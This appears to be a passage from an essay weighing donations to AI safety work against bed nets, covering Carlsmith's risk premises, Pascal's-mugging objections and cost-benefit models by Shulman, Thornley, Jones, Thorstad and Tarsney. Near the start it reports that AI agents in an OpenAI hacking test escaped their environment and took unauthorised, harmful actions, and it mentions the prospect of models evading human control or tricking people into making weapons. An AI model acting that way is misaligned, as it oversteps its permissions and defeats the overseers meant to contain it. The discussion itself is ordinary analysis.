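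A sceptic can point out that OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task and failed to contain them, so the incident may be better evidence of careless testing than of what agents do in ordinary use. Trying to do well on a test is also very different from trying to gain lasting power over people. The known facts fit both this sceptical reading and a more worried one. The break-ins do show that agents can take harmful, unauthorised actions outside the environment their developers meant to keep them in, but the damage was far below the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

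How far these incidents should move an estimate depends on how likely they would have been in a world where AI turns out to be safe. Carlsmith expected a good number of such "warning shots" even if people went on to solve the problem. Suppose a donor puts *p* at 10 percent, and thinks an incident like this was 90 percent likely by now if AI is heading for catastrophe and 60 percent likely if it isn't. The incident should then raise *p* to 14 percent. If the donor had thought it only 10 percent likely in a safe world, it should raise *p* to 50 percent.

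This also answers part of Kruel's complaint. On the first set of figures, a donor who had seen no such incident by now should have lowered *p* from 10 percent to 2.7 percent. Years of capable agents that never exceeded their permissions would have been evidence against the danger. But people rarely write down these probabilities in advance, so each side can easily say afterward that it expected what happened.

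### From break-ins to a lost world

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that the damage grows until people have permanently lost power. Nobody has direct evidence for this, and it may be impossible to get any in time to prevent it. In September 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made much the same complaint as Kruel when she told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Her complaint is fair for this premise, but less so for the earlier ones.

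Much of the disagreement is about what an AI could do in the physical world. AI researchers who expect extinction often suggest that a very capable system could use a biological weapon. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replied that a design is only the beginning, because making anything biological takes many delicate steps that usually fail. If it were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much smarter system might trick people into doing the work. Xing's objection relies on long experience of how laboratories work. Larsen could be right, but his reply is hard to test because it is about a system that doesn't exist yet.

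We can more easily observe whether people correct their mistakes in time. Soares predicted that they would waste any warning they got, because so many businesses would profit from carrying on. He pointed out that governments had failed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he also thought of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, two much smaller disasters that led countries to cut back on nuclear power.

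The reaction to the break-ins gives each of them some support. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his staff he was open to slowing down, and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, publicly called for the industry to slow down. But NDTV cites experts who say that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, has put speed ahead of safety. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", and that deploying them would be unacceptable.

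Carlsmith's last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, depends largely on values. He gave it 95 percent rather than 100 because AI systems might conceivably make good use of the future without us. No experiment could settle whether such a future would be good, but few people who accept the other five premises would find the possibility reassuring.

What a donor should do can therefore depend on the premise with the least evidence. Suppose the donor treats Carlsmith's first two premises as certain and raises the third from 40 to 60 percent because of what AI systems have done in tests. If the chance that the damage grows into a permanent loss of power is 40 percent, as Carlsmith thought, *p* is 15 percent, and the AI programme saves six times as many expected lives as bed nets. If the donor lowers that chance to 4 percent because of Xing's doubts, *p* is 1.5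 percent and the nets save more.

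## Does the case survive without tiny probabilities or astronomical stakes?

A donor who puts *p* at 10 percent can still feel that the $1 million AI programme is a Pascal's mugging, because with *r* at one in a million its chance of averting a catastrophe is only one in ten million. Another donor may accept those odds but refuse to count 10¹⁶ people who don't exist yet. If the case for AI safety work depends on both a tiny probability and an enormous future population, it will persuade few people who aren't already convinced.

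### Votes, engines and reactors

Robert Wiblin answers the worry about tiny probabilities in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*. He puts the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election at between one in 100,000 and one in ten million. People may doubt that the candidates differ enough to justify the effort, but he has never heard anyone dismiss campaigning just because the probability is low and the payoff high. He guesses that a talented person who spends a whole career on a major global risk has a chance of averting it that is only 10 to 100 times lower than the volunteer's chance of swinging the election.

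Pilots and safety engineers also prepare for unlikely accidents, and few people would call this unreasonable. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and such a failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, yet pilots rehearse for it throughout their careers. Existing nuclear reactors each have about a one-in-100,000 chance of core damage per year, and designers try to reduce this to one in ten million for new reactors.

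So the programme's one-in-ten-million chance is not too small to act on, if that estimate is correct. But engineers and election researchers can check their estimates against long records, whereas the programme's chance is a guess at *p* multiplied by a guess at *r*. Someone who thinks *r* is a thousand times lower will put the chance at one in ten billion and find the comparison with voting absurd. They disagree with Wiblin about how large the chance is, not about how to treat small probabilities.

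Wiblin adds that a rule against acting on small probabilities has odd implications for groups. Under such a rule, it could be wrong for one person to pursue a project but right for a hundred people, who would have about a hundred times the chance of success. Like Isaacs's objection about repeated risks, this problem comes from judging each small chance separately.

It makes more sense to ask what the whole effort could achieve than what one more dollar would add. Yudkowsky argued in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* that in any large project that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar can raise the chance of success only slightly. He would call the project a Pascal's wager only if a good outcome were very unlikely even with the whole effort. An online comment that is evidently his, *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, repeats the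 claim in its title because readers kept missing it.

Suppose the world spends $70 billion on AI safety over twenty years, enough for 70,000 programmes, and returns don't diminish. If *r* is one in a million, the programmes together have about a 0.7 percent chance of averting a catastrophe, which is small but not tiny. If *r* is one in ten billion, their combined chance is about one in 1.4 million, and a donor could fairly call the whole field a long shot.

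Some defenders go too far in claiming that any rule strict enough to exclude AI safety work would also exclude seat belts, voting and safer reactors. Drivers fasten billions of seat belts, so we can be certain that belts save lives, but an AI catastrophe can happen only once, and the whole field of AI safety may achieve nothing. A rule based on the whole effort's chance of success would allow seat belts, but would allow AI safety work only if *r* were high enough.

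### Counting only people alive now

The donor who won't count future people can set *V* at 8 billion. The table keeps *p* at 10 percent and varies what $1 million achieves. The last column counts only the 330 million people in the United States.

| r | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Cost per American life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 80,000 | $12.50 | $300 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 8,000 | $125 | $3,000 |
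| 10⁻⁶ | 800 | $1,250 | $30,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 80 | $12,500 | $300,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 8 | $125,000 | $3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 | $1.25 million | $30 million |

The programme is as cost-effective as bed nets, which save a life for $5,000, when *r* is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one part in four million. If *p* is 1 percent, *r* has to be ten times as high. The case can therefore hold without counting the far future, but no longer by an enormous margin.

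A government's test is much easier to pass. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Even if only American lives count, the programme passes that test if *r* is at least about 3 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 1/80 of the value needed to match bed nets.

### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley recommend resting the case on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already guides much of what governments do. They think the argument from future generations would justify too much spending. A government that accepted it, they argue, would cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would remove it.

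They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risk figures for the next century from Toby Ord's estimates: 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. These combine to about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear agreements and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

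At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so the package would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the value to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

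Most of these assumptions are deliberately cautious, but the figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit our evidence. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Imagining these worlds makes the claim vivid but adds no evidence for it. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. The package fails the test if the true figure is below about 0.06 points.

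The case for the pandemic measures is firmer, because pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year. AI safety work has no such historical record to support it, but it is also a small part of the proposed spending. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for it, which by their method would pay for itself if it reduced the decade's AI risk by about one part in 700.

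A charitable donor should draw a different conclusion from the same figures. Lowering the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. Even if the reduction were 0.5 points, each life would cost $16,000, over three times as much as with bed nets. The package is therefore a poor choice for a donor who can save a child for $5,000, even though it is a bargain for a government that routinely pays millions to save a citizen.

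### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, worked out how large a share of national income should go to the problem. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and lowering a one-off risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of several years. The best share *s* satisfies

**s / (1 − s) = η × δ × L**

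where δ is the risk that remains, η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and *L* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones takes 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for *L*, which gives 1.8 percent of GDP.

In his full model, η changes as spending rises. The baseline risk is 1 percent without any spending. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline also gives people ten years to act and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The optimal amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too small or the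 spending too ineffective. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones still favours spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

The baseline result looks too high on the paper's own numbers. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years comes to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. Lowering someone's risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 if their life is worth $10 million. The model seems to weigh the benefit of ten years' spending against the cost of one year's. If so, 15.8 percent is the right answer for a 10 percent risk, and for a 1 percent risk the baseline model should recommend spending nothing.

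That would still leave room for a small programme. In Jones's baseline, spending a whole year's GDP removes only a quarter of the risk, so the first $1 million removes about one part in 90 million. If the best early projects do much better, with *r* at one in a million, they save an American life for about $300,000 even when *p* is 1 percent. Whether the government should spend hundreds of billions depends on how quickly those projects run out, which is assumed in the model rather than measured.

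Other economists reach large figures by leaving out effectiveness. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner ask how much society should pay to make advanced AI completely safe while keeping its benefits, which in their optimistic case include economic growth of 30 percent a year. Even at the low risk they attribute to Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the danger, their answer is at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever. They call current underinvestment "colossal" because spending on AI safety is close to zero percent of GDP. But their figure is the value of a programme that removes all of the risk (*r* = 1). No available programme offers that, so a real one has to be judged by the part of the risk it removes.

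### How long a future should we expect?

Donors who do count future people need to know how many to expect. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that anyone who believes humanity faces high risks should expect a short future, and so should value each reduction in risk less than they might think.

Suppose every century has the same chance *h* of ending humanity, and each century we survive is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is

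**v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + v(1 − h)³ + … = v(1 − h)/h**

Now suppose we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later centuries alone. Our chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − *h* to 1 − *h* + *fh*. Every term in the sum grows in the same proportion, so the future is worth v(1 − h + fh)/h. Subtracting the old value gives

**gain = v × fh/h = f × v**

The risk *h* cancels out. Someone who puts it at 20 percent a century expects to prevent more catastrophes than someone who puts it at 1 percent, but each one prevented saves a shorter future. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth exactly one century of human life.

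For the AI programme, suppose that AI is the only danger this century and that later centuries bring others just as large. Then *f* is the same as *r*. If 8 billion people live in each century, the programme saves 8,000 expected lives, at $125 each. That is far below the billion lives it saves with *V* at 10¹⁶, but it is 40 times as many as bed nets save, and the programme would save more than bed nets as long as *r* was above 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Thorstad's argument removes the astronomical value, but the programme is still worth ten times as much as when only living people count.

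The usual reply is that the risk will fall. A safe and very capable AI might protect us from other dangers, as Muehlhauser argued, or people might settle other planets. If the risk is *h* this century and *k* in every later one, the gain becomes f × v × h/k. The table shows what the programme is worth if *h* is 10 percent.

| Risk in each later century | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 |
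| 1% | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 800,000 |
| 1 in a million | 800 million |

How far the risk falls matters more than how soon it falls. If the risk lasted for twenty centuries before dropping to one in a million, the programme would still save over 100 million expected lives.

Thorstad considers this hope poorly supported. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said that the idea of risk falling by many orders of magnitude and staying low is among the most speculative in the field. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, the risk must average less than two in a million per century. People can miss this if they treat a small cut in one century's risk as a small cut in the risk over all centuries. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad finds that correcting this error and two others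 brings the value of reducing risk well below the leading estimates.

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) considers a project with a small chance of preventing extinction in the next thousand years, and asks how long the difference it makes will last. At any time after those thousand years, some event may cancel the difference, such as a later catastrophe that kills everyone the project saved. If such events occur at a constant rate ρ per year, the difference lasts 1/ρ years on average.

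Tarsney builds two models. In the steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth in roughly its present condition, so the project's value is proportional to 1/ρ. In the cubic growth model, people eventually settle other star systems and the region they occupy grows with the cube of time, so the value is roughly proportional to 1/ρ⁴. Halving ρ doubles the value in the steady-state model and multiplies it by about 16 in the cubic one. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney chose assumptions that count against the far future, including pessimistic ones about how easily people can reduce existential risk, how fast they can travel between stars and how good future lives will be.

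He finds a strong case for prioritising the far future if we maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some reasonable views about the world, though, that case holds only because of those probabilities.

The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose a donor is 99.9 percent sure that ρ is one in a thousand, and otherwise thinks it is one in a billion. At the likelier rate alone, the AI programme saves 8,000 lives in the steady-state model. Averaging over both rates raises the figure to about 8 million, but nearly all of those lives come from a scenario in which the programme makes a difference with a probability of one in ten billion. A donor can ignore that scenario and still prefer the programme to nets, so here the tiny probabilities come from including the astronomical stakes.

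### What does a million dollars buy?

The case now depends on *r*, and few estimates of it have been published. In 2015 the careers charity 80,000 Hours thought that about $10 million a year was going to AI safety, and that doubling the effort would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a serious catastrophe. If doubling it for one year is enough, $1 million lowers the absolute risk by 1 in 100,000. When *p* is 10 percent, that makes *r* 1 in 10,000. If the doubling has to last twenty years, *r* is 20 times lower.

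The two economic arguments also imply values of *r*. Shulman and Thornley's package would remove 5.4 percent of the decade's combined risk for $400 billion, or 27 percent on their preferred estimate. In Jones's baseline, spending one year's US GDP removes a quarter of the risk. The table converts each estimate to the effect of spending $1 million and compares it with the 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ needed to match bed nets if *p* is 10 percent and only living people count.

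| Estimate | r per $1 million | Better than nets? |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, doubling for one year | 10⁻⁴ | yes |
| 80,000 Hours, doubling for twenty years | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | yes |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.5 points | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | yes |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.1 points | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | no |
| Jones's baseline, first $1 million | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | no |

The highest figure is about 9,000 times the lowest. The figures aren't directly comparable, since Shulman and Thornley's package is mostly about pandemics and Jones chose a round number to see what followed from it. None of them comes from observing how much a past programme reduced the risk. Models of the effect of one new researcher at MIRI have the same difficulty. Two such models estimated the chance that the researcher averts a catastrophe, and their ranges together run from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million.

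Evaluators can recommend charities without settling on a number. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, says that donations can reduce AI risk cost-effectively and has recommended four organisations, including the Institute for Law and AI and the research group FAR AI. In its announcement, it explains that philanthropists are needed mainly because companies are racing and governments lack staff and money, but it doesn't estimate how much risk each dollar removes. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that he doubts the projects donors fund have much impact and thinks some have done harm.

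*r* also depends on what would happen without the donor. A commenter on Founders Pledge's announcement argued that developers would suffer from extinction as much as anyone, so they already have a reason to avoid it. If a company would have paid for the same research anyway, a donor who funds it achieves nothing. Gilson reports that Jones instead sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that slowing down alone won't stop the others. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. In his view, donors do the most good by funding work that no company has a reason to pay for.

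The field has also grown since 2015. Pierson and Gibert report that Open Philanthropy increased its grants for global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, by 700 percent between 2019 and 2022. Suppose AI safety now receives $300 million a year, up from $10 million in 2015. If ten times the money does only twice as much good, as Karnofsky guessed, an extra dollar achieves about a tenth of what it did in 2015. It may achieve more if researchers have better ideas now that they can study the systems they worry about.

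In 2026 people who want AI to go well disagreed about how much large donors should give now. The philosopher William MacAskill argued that they should invest most of their money and wait until AI is improving very quickly. He reasoned that investments in AI may soar in the meantime, and that each dollar will then buy far more research because AI systems will do the work. He would still fund today's good opportunities, which he put at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and projects that make later giving more effective. In a draft, he suggested that a large donor might give away about 5 percent of their budget before the end of 2029. His critics favored 30 to 50 percent.

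The critics argued that new organisations need years to find good staff and learn what works, however much money arrives later. They also thought people might lose control of AI before it can solve the problem. Many future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies, so their money will grow just as fast. In the critics' example, someone with $1 billion could provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. If everyone's investments grow tenfold, that donor will later have $10 billion, but other donors will be giving a trillion dollars a year.

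The donor's share of the total would fall from a half to about 1 percent. If each year's donations do about the same total good regardless of their size, waiting is a mistake. But if a trillion dollars spent with the help of much better AI would do more than fifty times as much good as $2 billion does today, the donor should wait, provided the catastrophe doesn't come first.
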